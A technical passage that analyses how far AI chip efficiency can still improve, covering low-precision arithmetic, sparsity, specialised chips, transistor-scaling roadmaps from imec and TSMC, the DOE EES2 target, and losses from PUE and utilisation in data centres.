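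The speedup is also smaller than the ratio of peak rates on specification sheets. On Rubin, Khaki and colleagues' method multiplied matrices 1.7 to 3.1 times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, including the time to convert the activations, although the chip's peak rate at the lower precision is 8.75 times its 16-bit rate.

### Below 4 bits

Precision scaling laws estimate whether a designer should use fewer bits and more parameters. *QuEST* (2025) fits the loss as

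L = A × (N × eff(P))^(−α) + B × D^(−β) + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, E, α and β are fitted constants. The factor eff(P) gives the share of the model's capacity that survives at precision P. If eff is 0.7, a model with 10 billion parameters performs like a full-precision model with 7 billion.

Reducing the width from 4 to 2 bits fits twice as many parameters into the same memory, so for memory the change is worthwhile if eff(2) is more than half of eff(4). For arithmetic, eff(2) would only need to be more than a quarter of eff(4) if energy scaled exactly with the square of the width.

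Published fits differ on the best bit width. *QuEST*, which lowers the precision of both weights and activations, trained models stably down to 1 bit but found 4 bits slightly better than 3 and better than any greater width. *ParetoQ* (2025), which compares widths for weights, found that 2-bit, 3-bit and three-valued weights performed about equally well and often better than 4-bit weights, while 1-bit weights were clearly worse. The results may differ partly because activations are harder to compress than weights.

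These results come mostly from small models. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) fits its law to models with 0.8 to 3.9 billion parameters and at most 50 billion training tokens, 400 times fewer than Nemotron 3 Ultra used. Larger training runs may need more bits, since *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports that the best precision rises with compute. A theoretical analysis, *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026), finds that low precision need not limit how far a model's error can fall if the model and its training time keep growing. In some cases, though, low precision makes the error fall more slowly as compute increases, so the penalty would grow with scale.

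Different number formats could make better use of the same bits. Dally favours logarithmic numbers, which store a value's logarithm, so that multiplication becomes addition. With four bits for the magnitude, the worst rounding error is 9%, compared with 13% for a floating-point format and 33% for integers. Adding logarithmic numbers is harder because the chip has to convert them first, but Dally proposes doing part of the conversion once per sum instead of once per product.

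A further gain of about a factor of two from lower precision seems plausible, mostly for running models. Neither Rubin nor any other chip in the earlier table has a format narrower than FP4, so manufacturers do not yet seem convinced that a 2-bit format would be worth the circuitry.

### Sparsity

Many neural network weights are close to zero, and a chip can save work by skipping them. NVIDIA's chips support a pattern called 2:4 sparsity, in which at most two of every four neighbouring numbers are nonzero. The chip stores those two with their positions and does half the multiplications. The fixed pattern keeps all the arithmetic units equally busy, which is difficult if the zeros can be anywhere.

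Sparsity saves less memory at lower precision, because recording the positions of the kept numbers takes the same space at any precision. When two numbers out of four are kept, their positions take 4 bits. At 16 bits per number, a group of four shrinks from 64 bits to 36, a saving of 44%. At 4 bits per number, it shrinks from 16 bits to 12, a saving of 25%.

Nominal speed gains from sparsity have shrunk too. Dally counted sparsity as a factor of two, but Rubin's sparse FP4 rate of 50 PFLOP/s is only 1.4 times its dense rate. Khaki and colleagues use the feature to round more accurately rather than to skip work. Their method represents each set of activations as the sum of two sparse sets, which takes as many multiplications as the dense version.

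Model designers already get a larger saving without special circuits. Nemotron 3 Ultra is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 55 billion of its 550 billion parameters for each token, so it skips 90% of its weights. Because it skips them in whole blocks, the chip does not need to record the position of each nonzero weight. Forecasters usually count this saving as an improvement in algorithms, so including it in hardware headroom as well would count it twice.

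Sparser patterns could still help if models kept their accuracy. In 2024, Dally expected another factor of 10 from sparsity, number representation and data movement combined. If precision contributes a factor of 2 and sparsity a factor of 1.4 to 2, data movement has to supply the remaining factor of 2.5 to 3.6. He also expected a further gain of 10 to 100 times from more efficient and specialised models, but that gain comes from software.

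### Specialised chips

Specialised circuits can be thousands of times as efficient as general-purpose processors. In Dally's example, a processor uses 250 picojoules to execute an instruction that adds two 16-bit integers, although the addition itself needs only 0.032 picojoules. AI chips already achieve most of this gain through matrix instructions, so further specialisation would save much less energy.

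The 4-bit test chip described earlier gives an idea of how much efficiency could improve. At its normal voltage, it is 2.0 to 2.6 times as efficient as Rubin at FP4, but it does not have to power any HBM. At low voltage, it is five to six times as efficient, but NVIDIA took that measurement with half of the input values set to zero.

Running at low voltage also takes far more silicon. The test chip has an area of 0.153 square millimetres and performs 1,024 multiply-adds per cycle, or 0.31 trillion operations per second at its lowest clock rate of 152 MHz. Matching Rubin's 35 PFLOP/s would take about 112,000 copies of the chip. Their total area would be 17,000 square millimetres, roughly 20 times that of an H100.

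Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff argued in *The Accelerator Wall* (2019) that specialisation eventually stops producing gains. They divided each chip's improvement by the improvement its transistors alone would have provided, and treated the ratio as the gain from specialisation. In mature applications such as Bitcoin mining, most of the improvement came from transistors. Designers had already found the good circuits for a fixed calculation, so further progress depended on manufacturing.

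A simpler version of this test gives a similar result for AI chips at constant precision. According to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, Rubin has 336 billion transistors, 4.2 times as many as the H100.

| Comparison, H100 to Rubin | Gain in peak rate | Gain per transistor |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 to FP16 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 8-bit to 8-bit | 8.8 | 2.1 |
| 8-bit to FP4 | 17.7 | 4.2 |

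At 16 bits, all of the gain comes from using more transistors. The gains per transistor at 8 and 4 bits come from devoting more of the chip to these formats, which can continue only until nearly all of the arithmetic circuitry is used for them.

Specialisation can also change the balance between arithmetic and memory. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* describes the Groq 3 LPU, a chip that NVIDIA sells alongside Rubin for running models. It keeps its data in 500 megabytes of on-chip memory with a bandwidth of 150 terabytes per second, and performs 1.2 PFLOP/s at FP8. It therefore performs 8 operations for each byte it can read, compared with about 800 for Rubin, which makes it much better suited to small batches. But storing a 70-billion-parameter model in 8 bits would take 140 of these chips.

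A still more specialised chip would have one model's weights built into its circuits. It would never need to fetch them from memory, and its multipliers could be very simple. FP4 has eight magnitudes, including zero. Multiplying an integer by 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 only shifts its bits, and multiplying by 1.5, 3 or 6 takes one addition.

The energy saved by fixing the weights in hardware depends heavily on the workload. With the memory figures from the previous section, reading the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model for a single user takes about 1.9 joules per token, while the arithmetic on them takes 7 to 9 millijoules on Rubin. For short prompts, fixed weights could therefore cut energy use more than 200-fold. In a batch of 1,000 users with contexts of 128,000 tokens, reading the weights accounts for only 0.3% of the energy, because the chip also has to read every user's KV cache.

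Size is another constraint. Even at one transistor per bit, 70 billion 4-bit weights need 280 billion transistors, most of Rubin's total, before counting any arithmetic circuits. The chip would also become obsolete along with its model.

### The argument between Dettmers and Fu

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI who helped develop 4-bit methods, argues that these sources of improvement are exhausted. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), he wrote that GPUs reached their best performance per cost around 2018. Since then, he argued, manufacturers have relied on features that can be introduced only once: 16-bit numbers, matrix circuits, HBM, hardware for moving blocks of data, 8-bit numbers and finally 4-bit numbers. He expects any further change of number format to trade memory use against speed, and rack-level improvements to run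 out in 2026 or 2027.

Dettmers argues from the physics of data movement that manufacturers can easily add FLOP/s that the memory cannot supply with data. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but a larger memory is on average further from the circuits that use it. For example, the specifications in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* show that NVIDIA's GB300 system has a 50% higher FP4 rate than the GB200 but the same memory bandwidth.

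Dan Fu, who leads low-level GPU software work at Together AI, replied a week later. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argues that large training runs often use only about 20% of a chip's peak rate and running models often uses less than 10%, so better software and 4-bit training could get much more from existing chips. Fu adds that current models were trained on older hardware and do not yet reflect what the newest clusters can do. The two repeated these positions in *The End of GPU Scaling?*, a January 2026 debate on The MAD Podcast.

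Rubin is a good test of Dettmers's claim because its narrowest format is no narrower than its predecessor's. At 16 bits, the claim largely holds for recent generations, since Rubin's efficiency of 1.7 to 2.2e12 FLOP/J is about the same as the B200's. But the claim is too strong for the whole period since 2018. Rubin is four to five times as efficient at 16 bits as NVIDIA's V100, which was released in 2017 and performed 125 trillion operations per second at 300 watts.

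The evidence from Rubin against his view is clearer at 8 and 4 bits. In both formats, Rubin is about twice as efficient as the B200 and 3.5 times as fast, and these gains did not come from a new number width. Memory bandwidth also rose, from 8 terabytes per second on the B200 and B300 to between 20 and 22 on Rubin, depending on the source. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) calculates that Rubin can perform 795 FP8 operations per byte read from memory, up from about 625 on the B300, but that the ratio for FP4 fell from about 1,900 to 1,600 because bandwidth grew slightly faster than FP4 arithmetic.

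These figures are not enough to settle the claim about cost, which depends on prices as well as speed. A weaker version of Dettmers's argument could also still be right, because much of Rubin's gain came from a newer manufacturing process, more silicon and a shift of circuitry towards short numbers, none of which can continue indefinitely.

Fu was right about 4-bit training, as Nemotron 3 Ultra showed within months, but the gains he describes are also finite. Raising utilisation from 20% to 50% would multiply useful output by 2.5, and moving from FP8 to FP4 would at best multiply it by another two to three, for a combined factor of at most 5 to 7.5. The utilisation gain would bring chips closer to their existing peak without raising it.

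## Estimates from transistor scaling and industry roadmaps

In Dally's breakdown, better manufacturing supplied only a factor of three of the gain since 2012. Future progress will depend more heavily on transistors, because the larger sources of that gain have little room left to improve. Some forecasters estimate how much transistors can still contribute by extrapolating the features of past chips up to a size limit. Manufacturers and research institutes also publish roadmaps, which give a more direct view of the next 10 to 15 years.

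### Epoch AI's model of GPU performance

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* fits a statistical model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Out of 21 candidate features, it uses two to predict a chip's peak FP32 rate: the number of cores (small processors that work in parallel) and the process size, the figure in nanometres by which manufacturers name each generation of their technology. The fitted equation is

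log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.919 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.397 × log₁₀(process size)

Doubling the number of cores raises the predicted rate by 89%, while halving the process size without adding cores raises it by only 32%. Smaller transistors therefore increase the predicted rate mainly by allowing more cores to fit on the chip.

In the data, the number of cores doubled every 2.7 years and process size halved every 4.8 years. The model continues both trends until each reaches a limit. Epoch AI set the hard lower limit on process size at 0.7 nanometres, which is the fin width of an experimental transistor from 2020 and not much more than the width of a silicon atom. Heat or electron tunnelling could stop miniaturisation earlier, so the model samples a separate limit for each of 1,000 simulation runs. Most of the sampled limits are below 3 nanometres, and the distribution's median is 1.5.

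The resulting curve has two kinks. At the first, transistors stop shrinking, so a chip of a given size can gain cores only if each core uses fewer transistors. The lowest number in the data is 600,000 transistors per core, and GPUs used for machine learning have at least about 2.4 million. The simulation draws the minimum number per core from a distribution with a median of about 1.35 million. The second kink occurs when a chip reaches that minimum, after which the curve is flat.

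For the fastest GPUs, the median dates for the kinks are 2030 and 2033, and the model predicts a plateau between 2027 and 2035, at 1e14 to 1e15 FP32 FLOP/s. When Epoch AI fitted the median GPU instead, the predicted plateau was higher, at 3e14 to 5e15 FLOP/s, although the same physical limits apply to both. Epoch AI trusts the result for the fastest GPUs more, but the difference shows how much the predicted plateau depends on the fitted trends.

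### The forecast and the chips of 2026

The forecast covers ordinary FP32 arithmetic and excludes tensor cores, NVIDIA's matrix circuits. NVIDIA's specifications give both rates.

| Chip | FP32 without matrix circuits (TFLOP/s) | Dense FP16 with matrix circuits (TFLOP/s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 67 | 990 | 15 |
| B200 | 80 | 2,500 | 31 |
| Rubin | 130 | 4,000 | 31 |

Rubin's 1.3e14 FLOP/s is already within the plateau range, the top of which is less than eight times higher. Growth has also slowed. The fitted trend for top GPUs, a doubling every 2.7 years, would have multiplied the H100's rate by 2.8 in four years, but Rubin is only 1.9 times as fast as the H100.

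This is weak support for the model, because transistors have not stopped shrinking. Rubin has 4.2 times as many transistors as the H100, and NVIDIA has used most of the extra ones for purposes other than FP32. Rubin's dense FP4 rate is about 270 times its FP32 rate, so a plateau in FP32 would be poor evidence about the arithmetic that AI models use.

The ceiling also depends on chip size, which stays roughly constant in the model. At 1.35 million transistors per core, Rubin's 336 billion transistors would be enough for about 250,000 cores. The regression then gives 6.8e14 FLOP/s with today's 3-nanometre process. A manufacturer could get close to the top of the range without further miniaturisation by joining two large dies, as NVIDIA does, and filling them with simple cores.

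Epoch AI lists two other omissions from the model. Stacking circuits in three dimensions could raise the ceiling, and heat, which the model includes only indirectly through some of the size limits it draws on, could lower it. The model also has no variable for power, so it can't be used to estimate headroom in FLOP/J.

### The figure for computation per dollar

Epoch AI converts the plateau into 1e22 to 1e23 FLOP per dollar, assuming constant prices and three years of use. This seems to be a mistake, because the range is the lifetime output of one GPU and would be correct per dollar only if a GPU cost one dollar. Three years are 9.5e7 seconds, so a GPU that performs 1e14 FLOP/s completes 9.5e21 FLOP in that time, and one that performs 1e15 FLOP/s completes 9.5e22. In a footnote to the figure, Epoch AI adds that owners might keep GPUs for longer than three years once miniaturisation ends,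 but it gives no price there.

If the price is $30,000, which Ho and colleagues used for an H100, the range falls by about 4.5 orders of magnitude, to between 3e17 and 3e18 FLOP per dollar. An H100 with the same price and lifetime delivers 2e17 FLOP per dollar in FP32. The model therefore implies that FLOP per dollar could reach 1.5 to 15 times that of the H100.

### Transistor density

Epoch AI cites a 2021 argument by the writer Veedrac that transistor density could probably rise by a factor of 20 to 100, depending on whether manufacturers can stack circuits without too much extra wiring.

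Veedrac's factor of 20 compares the GPUs of the time, which had about 50 million transistors per square millimetre, with the roughly one billion that the IRDS implied for 2028. For further gains, Veedrac considered stacking 100 layers, each 40 micrometres thick, into a block 4 millimetres high, which would hold about 100 trillion transistors on a 30 × 30 millimetre base. Flash memory with 144 layers was already on sale, which suggested that tall structures could be affordable.

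The factor of 100 seems to be a further step beyond that stack, in which each transistor would still take up about 2 billion atoms of silicon, mostly because of the thickness of the layers. If a transistor were as compact vertically as it is horizontally, and wiring and power delivery multiplied its volume by ten, it would need about 20 million atoms. Veedrac presented this as physically possible but gave no date or design.

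Transistor density has risen about as fast as Veedrac's long-run trend of doubling every 2.5 years. Rubin's transistors are spread over two dies, each close to the largest size lithography machines can print (about 860 square millimetres), so its density is roughly 200 million transistors per square millimetre. That is four times the 2021 figure, and it would have to rise another fivefold to reach one billion.

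The remaining factor will probably take much longer than two years. SemiWiki put the densest processes at under 300 million transistors per square millimetre in 2024 and suggested that about 1,500 million might be possible in the mid to late 2030s with transistor channels only a few atoms thick.

The 2026 roadmap from imec, a Belgian institute that develops manufacturing technology with the major chipmakers, gives the intermediate steps. The table uses dimensions from Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (2026). Cell height is the height of a standard logic block, and multiplying it by the gate pitch gives a common measure of the area that logic takes up.

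| Node | Year | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Density relative to N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 | 132 | 1.0 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 | 98 | 1.5 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 3.2 |

Transistor density on this roadmap rises 3.2-fold in 12 years, doubling about every seven years. If density starts at 300 million transistors per square millimetre at N2, it would reach about one billion in 2038, ten years later than in Veedrac's extrapolation.

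Most of the gain comes from shorter cells. imec's *The Si-based logic scaling roadmap* introduces the complementary FET (CFET), which stacks the two kinds of transistor in a CMOS gate, from the A7 node onwards. The 2022 IRDS had projected such stacked transistors for around 2028. Commercial chips may arrive later than even imec's current dates. Wccftech reports that another imec roadmap puts the first node below one nanometre in 2034, and notes that the years in that roadmap mark the end of development rather than the start of production.

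The table also shows a problem with Epoch AI's model, which used process size because it had closely followed the smallest dimension of real transistors. Node names no longer correspond to any dimension on the chip, as *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) explains. N2 stands for 2 nanometres and A7 for 7 angstroms, or 0.7 nanometres. From N2 to A7, the length in the name halves every 4.6 years, almost exactly the trend in Epoch AI's data, while the gate pitch shrinks by only 12% in total. If the names continue as planned, they will pass the supposed atomic limit of 0.7 nanometres in 2035, even though no part of the transistor will be that small.

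Greater density could help with memory as well as logic. On imec's roadmap, the density of memory built into the silicon layer beneath the chip rises from 40 to 300 megabits per square millimetre by 2041. At that density, one square centimetre would hold 3.75 gigabytes. (The article gives 37 megabytes, which is 100 times too low.) NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU has 0.5 gigabytes on the whole chip.

More transistors do not necessarily mean more computation per joule. If cell area shrinks by a factor of 3.2, the wires between cells become about 1.8 times shorter, and the energy needed to charge them falls by the same factor at constant voltage. If the supply voltage also drops from 0.7 to 0.6 volts, as the IRDS projects, the energy falls by a factor of 2.4. In both cases density rises faster than energy per switch falls, so a fully active chip running at the same speed would release more heat per unit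 of area, about 1.8 times as much at constant voltage and 1.3 times as much at the lower voltage.

Stacking makes this much worse. If each of Veedrac's 100 layers released as much heat per square millimetre as an H100 does, the stack would give off 77 kilowatts. Veedrac thought that cooling channels inside the stack could remove the heat, but they would not reduce the energy used per operation.

### Power savings per node

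Foundries, which manufacture chips for other companies, publish a power saving for each new node. The table shows the claims of TSMC, which makes NVIDIA's GPUs. The first row is from Semiconductor Digest and the others are from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026).

| Step | Volume production | Power saving at equal speed | Density gain |
|---|---|---|---|
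| N3 to N2 | 2025 | 30% | 1.15 |
| N2P to A16 | 2027 | 15–20% | 1.07–1.10 |
| N2 to A14 | 2028 | 25–30% | 1.2 |
| A16 to A12 | 2029 | not published | not published |

N2P is an improved version of N2. A16 and A12 are meant for AI and other data-centre chips. They deliver power through the back of the silicon, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front. TSMC also sells smaller updates such as N2U, which the company says uses 8% to 10% less power than N2P (TSMC, 2026).

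A customer can use each improvement to save power or gain speed, but cannot get the full amount of both. A14, for example, offers 25% to 30% less power than N2 at the same speed, or 10% to 15% more speed at the same power.

A chip that uses 30% less power at the same speed uses 0.7 times as much energy per operation, so its efficiency rises by a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43. The gains from successive nodes multiply. Tom's Hardware expects A12 to improve on A16 about as much as A14 improves on N2. If it does, going from N3, the generation used for Rubin, through N2 and A16 to A12 would raise efficiency by a factor of 2.2 to 2.6. TSMC began N3 production in 2023, so this is a gain of 14% to 17% a year up to 2029, less than half the 40% a year that Epoch AI measured for AI chips.

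The longer-run rate may be lower, because A16's new power delivery is an extra step between full nodes. A full node now arrives about every three years. If each one cuts power by 25% to 30%, efficiency rises by 10% to 13% a year, or 2.6- to 3.3-fold in a decade. Rubin's 16-bit efficiency is 1.2 to 1.6 times that of the H100, which is consistent with this estimate because the two chips are about one full node apart.

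Continuing at this rate for 12 years would give a 3.2- to 4.2-fold gain, somewhat more than the 1.8- to 2.4-fold gain from shorter wires and lower voltage on imec's roadmap. The foundry claims therefore look slightly optimistic as a long-run trend, unless transistors improve in other ways. Both ranges are near the low end of the 2- to 12-fold range that Frank and Edwards gave for conventional logic. Closing the 130- to 170-fold gap between Rubin and the 16-bit CMOS ceiling would take 40 to 55 years at 10% to 13% a year.

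The IRDS is harder to read as a forecast. According to IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS™) 2024 Edition* (2024), the chapter on logic and memory sets out what manufacturers would have to achieve to keep improving power, performance, area and cost over 15 years. So its numbers are conditional on solving the problems it describes. The latest edition on IEEE's *IRDS Roadmap* page is the 2025 Update. Epoch AI quotes the 2022 edition, in which the shrinking of basic dimensions was expected to "slow down and saturate around 2028". Ho and colleagues used the IRDS gate pitch of 38 nanometres for 2037, which is close to imec's 39 nanometres for 2038.

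TSMC's figures are the closest to a forecast because they describe specific products that customers already plan to use, though A16 has slipped from 2026 to 2027.

### The Department of Energy's target

The US Department of Energy has a far more ambitious goal. Its Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades (EES2) programme, launched in 2022, aims to double the energy efficiency of microelectronics every two years, for a 1,000-fold improvement in twenty years. *Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades Research and Development Roadmap* (Kaarsberg and Shankar, 2024) states that the roadmap is meant to set benchmarks for technology developers to beat, and is not a plan or a forecast. SLAC's *EES2 Pledge Signing Ceremony Program* (June 2025) repeats the same target.

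Sources differ on the efficiency target for the first decade. Doubling every two years gives a 32-fold gain after ten years, but *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* describes the target as 100-fold in ten years and 1,000-fold in twenty. Efficiency would then have to grow 58% a year in the first decade and 26% a year in the second. The summary of *Energy Efficiency Scaling for 2 Decades (EES2) Roadmap for Computing* (Kaarsberg, Atulasimha and colleagues, 2024) gives only the 20-year figure, so the 32-fold gain seems closer to the official goal.

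The table compares these targets with the savings from manufacturing, assuming that a full node continues to save 25% to 30% every three years.

| Target | Gain from new nodes | Gain needed from everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 32-fold in 10 years | 2.6–3.3 | 10–12 |
| 100-fold in 10 years | 2.6–3.3 | 30–38 |
| 1,000-fold in 20 years | 6.8–10.8 | 93–147 |

On a logarithmic scale, new nodes cover 28% to 34% of the official 32-fold target and 21% to 26% of the 100-fold version. If nodes improved for ten years at the faster rate of TSMC's data-centre nodes up to 2029, they would give a factor of 3.8 to 4.8. Other improvements would then have to supply a factor of about seven to eight to reach the 32-fold target.

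The programme's roadmap covers 55 technologies, including new transistors, packaging, circuit designs and software. Kaarsberg and Shankar write that none of them would be enough by itself. They measure energy per application as well as per bit and per instruction, so a more efficient algorithm could count towards the 1,000-fold goal without changing a chip's FLOP/J.

The target required a fourfold gain in efficiency from 2022 to 2026. From the H100 to Rubin, the efficiency of AI chips rose by a factor of at most 3.4 at equal precision. They meet the target only if the H100 is measured at FP8 and Rubin at FP4.

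According to Invest-NL's *Semicon Deep Dive* (2025), TSMC's chairman Mark Liu predicted in 2021 that the "energy-efficient performance" of chips would continue to double every two years. That is a factor of 2.8 every three years, twice the gain from TSMC's own power savings for a full node. The chip designer AMD set a goal of a 30-fold improvement by 2025 and later a 100-fold improvement by 2027, which must also depend mostly on changes other than manufacturing.

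Simulations at Sandia National Laboratories show why better transistors alone cannot reach the Department of Energy's target. *Predictive first-principles simulations* puts the switching energy of a current transistor at 30 to 50 attojoules (3e-17 to 5e-17 joules), about 100 times the 0.4 attojoules needed for reliable switching despite thermal noise. A digital multiplication and addition together take at least 0.1 picojoules, the energy of 2,000 to 3,300 such switches. If wires account for half of the energy, even a 100-fold improvement in the transistors would only double the circuit's efficiency. The rest of the gain would have to come from shorter wires, lower voltages on those wires, or circuits that need far fewer switching events per operation. The Sandia team favours analog circuits, which the CMOS ceiling of Ho and colleagues does not cover.

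## Losses between the chip and the finished computation

The ceilings and roadmaps so far describe how much arithmetic a chip can do with the electricity it receives. A data centre also has to power other processors, network equipment and cooling, and its AI chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. The useful computation it gets from each joule is

delivered FLOP/J = peak chip FLOP/J × chip share × 1/PUE × utilisation

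The chip share is the power the AI chips draw divided by the power all the computing equipment draws, including CPUs, memory, network cards and fans. Engineers find it by metering whole servers at the plug.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data center's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches the computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.2, each kilowatt-hour that reaches the equipment requires another 0.2 kilowatt-hours for cooling, pumps and losses in power distribution.

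Utilisation here means model FLOP utilisation (MFU), which Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, define as

MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) / peak FLOP/s

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, plus some for attention. Two of the six compute the model's output, and about four compute how to adjust the parameters. An H100 that trains a 70-billion-parameter model at 800 tokens per second therefore does about 3.4e14 useful FLOP/s, or 34% of its 16-bit peak.

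The "GPU utilisation" that monitoring software displays is the share of time in which the chip is running anything at all, so it can be much higher than model FLOPs utilisation (MFU). When Enskat and Wiesner trained models on one text at a time, NVIDIA GPUs showed 40% to 55% GPU utilisation but an MFU of only about 1%.

### An H100 in a data centre

A standard server with eight H100s has a rated power of 10.2 kilowatts. The GPUs account for 5.6 kilowatts of this, so the chip share is 0.55. The example uses a PUE of 1.25, the value for Blackwell systems in NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt*. It uses a utilisation of 35%, the bottom of the range that Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, describe as healthy for training.

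| Step | Factor | FLOP/J remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit rate at rated chip power | – | 1.41e12 |
| Chip share | 0.55 | 7.8e11 |
| 1/PUE | 0.80 | 6.2e11 |
| Utilisation | 0.35 | 2.2e11 |

The estimate that only about 15% of the specified efficiency is left overstates the loss, because servers usually draw less than their rated power. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports that a GPU server drew a median of 7.92 kilowatts while training a language model and reached only 8.48 kilowatts in a stress test of all its processors. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) adds data from multi-server training and finds that demanding workloads averaged at most 76% of rated power.

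The peak FLOP/J figure is based on the chip's rated power, so the chips' share of server power should also be calculated from rated power. Dividing the chips' rated 5.6 kilowatts by the 7.92 kilowatts that the server actually draws gives a share of 0.71, which raises the delivered efficiency to 2.8e11 FLOP/J, or 20% of the peak figure.

A GPU's power falls much more slowly than its utilisation. Enskat and Wiesner found that power rises roughly linearly with model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), starting from a high base. At a batch size of 1, MFU was below 1.3%, but power was still about 60% of its level at a batch size of 128, where MFU was 28% to 44%. Each useful operation therefore took at least 13 times as much energy at the smaller batch size.

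Latif and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained an image classifier with two batch sizes. Training with the larger batch was 5.1 times as fast but drew 34% more power, so total energy fell by a factor of about four, from 123 to 30 kilowatt-hours. A gain in utilisation therefore saves somewhat less energy than the formula suggests when its other factors are held fixed.

### Cooling and power conversion

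The largest operators have almost exhausted the savings available from lowering PUE. Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* gives a fleet average of 1.09 in its 2026 figures, with established campuses between 1.04 and 1.15. The average was already 1.10 in 2022.

Most of the industry is less efficient. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) reports an average power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.52 per facility, or 1.36 when larger sites are given more weight. New large sites routinely report 1.3 or lower. NVIDIA expects 1.1 for Rubin systems, which use only liquid cooling and can run on water at 45°C. In many climates, outside air can cool water to that temperature with little help from chillers.

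*Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a study funded by Amazon's cloud division, finds that among the twenty largest operators, those that design both their servers and their buildings tend to have lower PUEs. Some operators also lower PUE by evaporating more water for cooling.

A lower PUE does not always mean lower energy use, because server fans count as computing equipment. Suppose a 10-kilowatt server uses 1 kilowatt for its fans, and the building adds 2 kilowatts for cooling and power conversion, for a PUE of 1.2. If liquid cooling replaces the fans and adds 0.1 kilowatts of pumping to the building's overhead, total power falls from 12 to 11.1 kilowatts, but the PUE rises to 1.23. The delivered-efficiency formula avoids this problem as long as the chip share and the PUE use the same figure for equipment power.

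NVIDIA writes that up to 40% of the power at a gigawatt-scale site can be lost before it reaches computing equipment. If all of that were wasted energy, the PUE would be 1.67, worse than the industry average. The figure therefore seems to include power that operators reserve but never draw. Using this reserve would let operators run more chips on the same grid connection but would not change the computation per joule. At the site that Latif and colleagues studied, for example, the power supply for each five-server rack could have supported a sixth server.

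### Other server parts and idle machines

Estimates of the chips' share of power depend on which parts they count. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) describes H100 servers in which four GPUs can draw 2,800 watts and two CPUs can draw 720. The GPUs would account for 80% of that total, but it leaves out peripherals. None of the server figures include the switches that connect servers in a training cluster, so the chips' share of a cluster's power is somewhat lower.

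Rubin's share may be higher. NVIDIA plans for 2.5 kilowatts of site power per GPU, which leaves about 2.27 kilowatts for computing equipment at a PUE of 1.1. If each chip runs in its 1.8-kilowatt efficiency mode (an unofficial figure), the chip's share of the computing equipment's power is 0.79.

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most complete measurement of energy use in a working service. Google metered the machines that ran its Gemini assistant in May 2025 and found that the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours, or about 860 joules.

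| Component | Energy per prompt (Wh) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in active machines | 0.14 | 58% |
| CPUs and memory in active machines | 0.06 | 25% |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | 10% |
| Cooling and power conversion | 0.02 | 8% |

Elsworth and colleagues split each machine's energy between active and idle time, added the facility overhead from the PUE, and divided the total by the number of prompts. The result excludes training, users' devices and the networks outside the machines. They consider the energy used by the data centre's internal network negligible for a text prompt, but it would not be negligible for large training runs.

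The AI chips used 70% of the energy in the active machines, nearly the same as the H100 server's corrected chip share. Total energy was 1.72 times the energy of the AI chips alone. Elsworth and colleagues got 0.10 watt-hours when they counted only the AI chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres. Many published estimates are similarly narrow, so they can miss more than half of the energy.

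Google keeps idle machines ready for surges in demand and for equipment failures. Latif and colleagues measured an H100 server drawing 1.86 kilowatts when idle, 23% of its power during language-model training. If Google's machines behave similarly, the 10% of their energy used while idle implies that they are idle roughly a third of the time. Software can reduce idle time by moving models between machines as demand changes. Google credits better machine utilisation with a 1.4-fold reduction in energy per prompt over the year to May 2025, and improvements to the models with a 23-fold reduction.

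### Utilisation in training

Many recent training runs have an MFU well below the 35% in the example. Pedersen and colleagues at NVIDIA found an average of about 20% across a group of the company's internal clusters, although only about a fifth of the workloads reported their MFU. In a separate set of 608 training jobs on H100s, the average was 25.1%. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for training a 501-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on B300 GPUs. According to an internal xAI memo reported by The Information, the company's MFU was around 11% across some 500,000 GPUs.

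Reported values can also be far too high. The software for one job in NVIDIA's clusters reported 54% because it counted the model's expert subnetworks as if they worked on 2,048 numbers per token instead of 512. The corrected figure was 18%.

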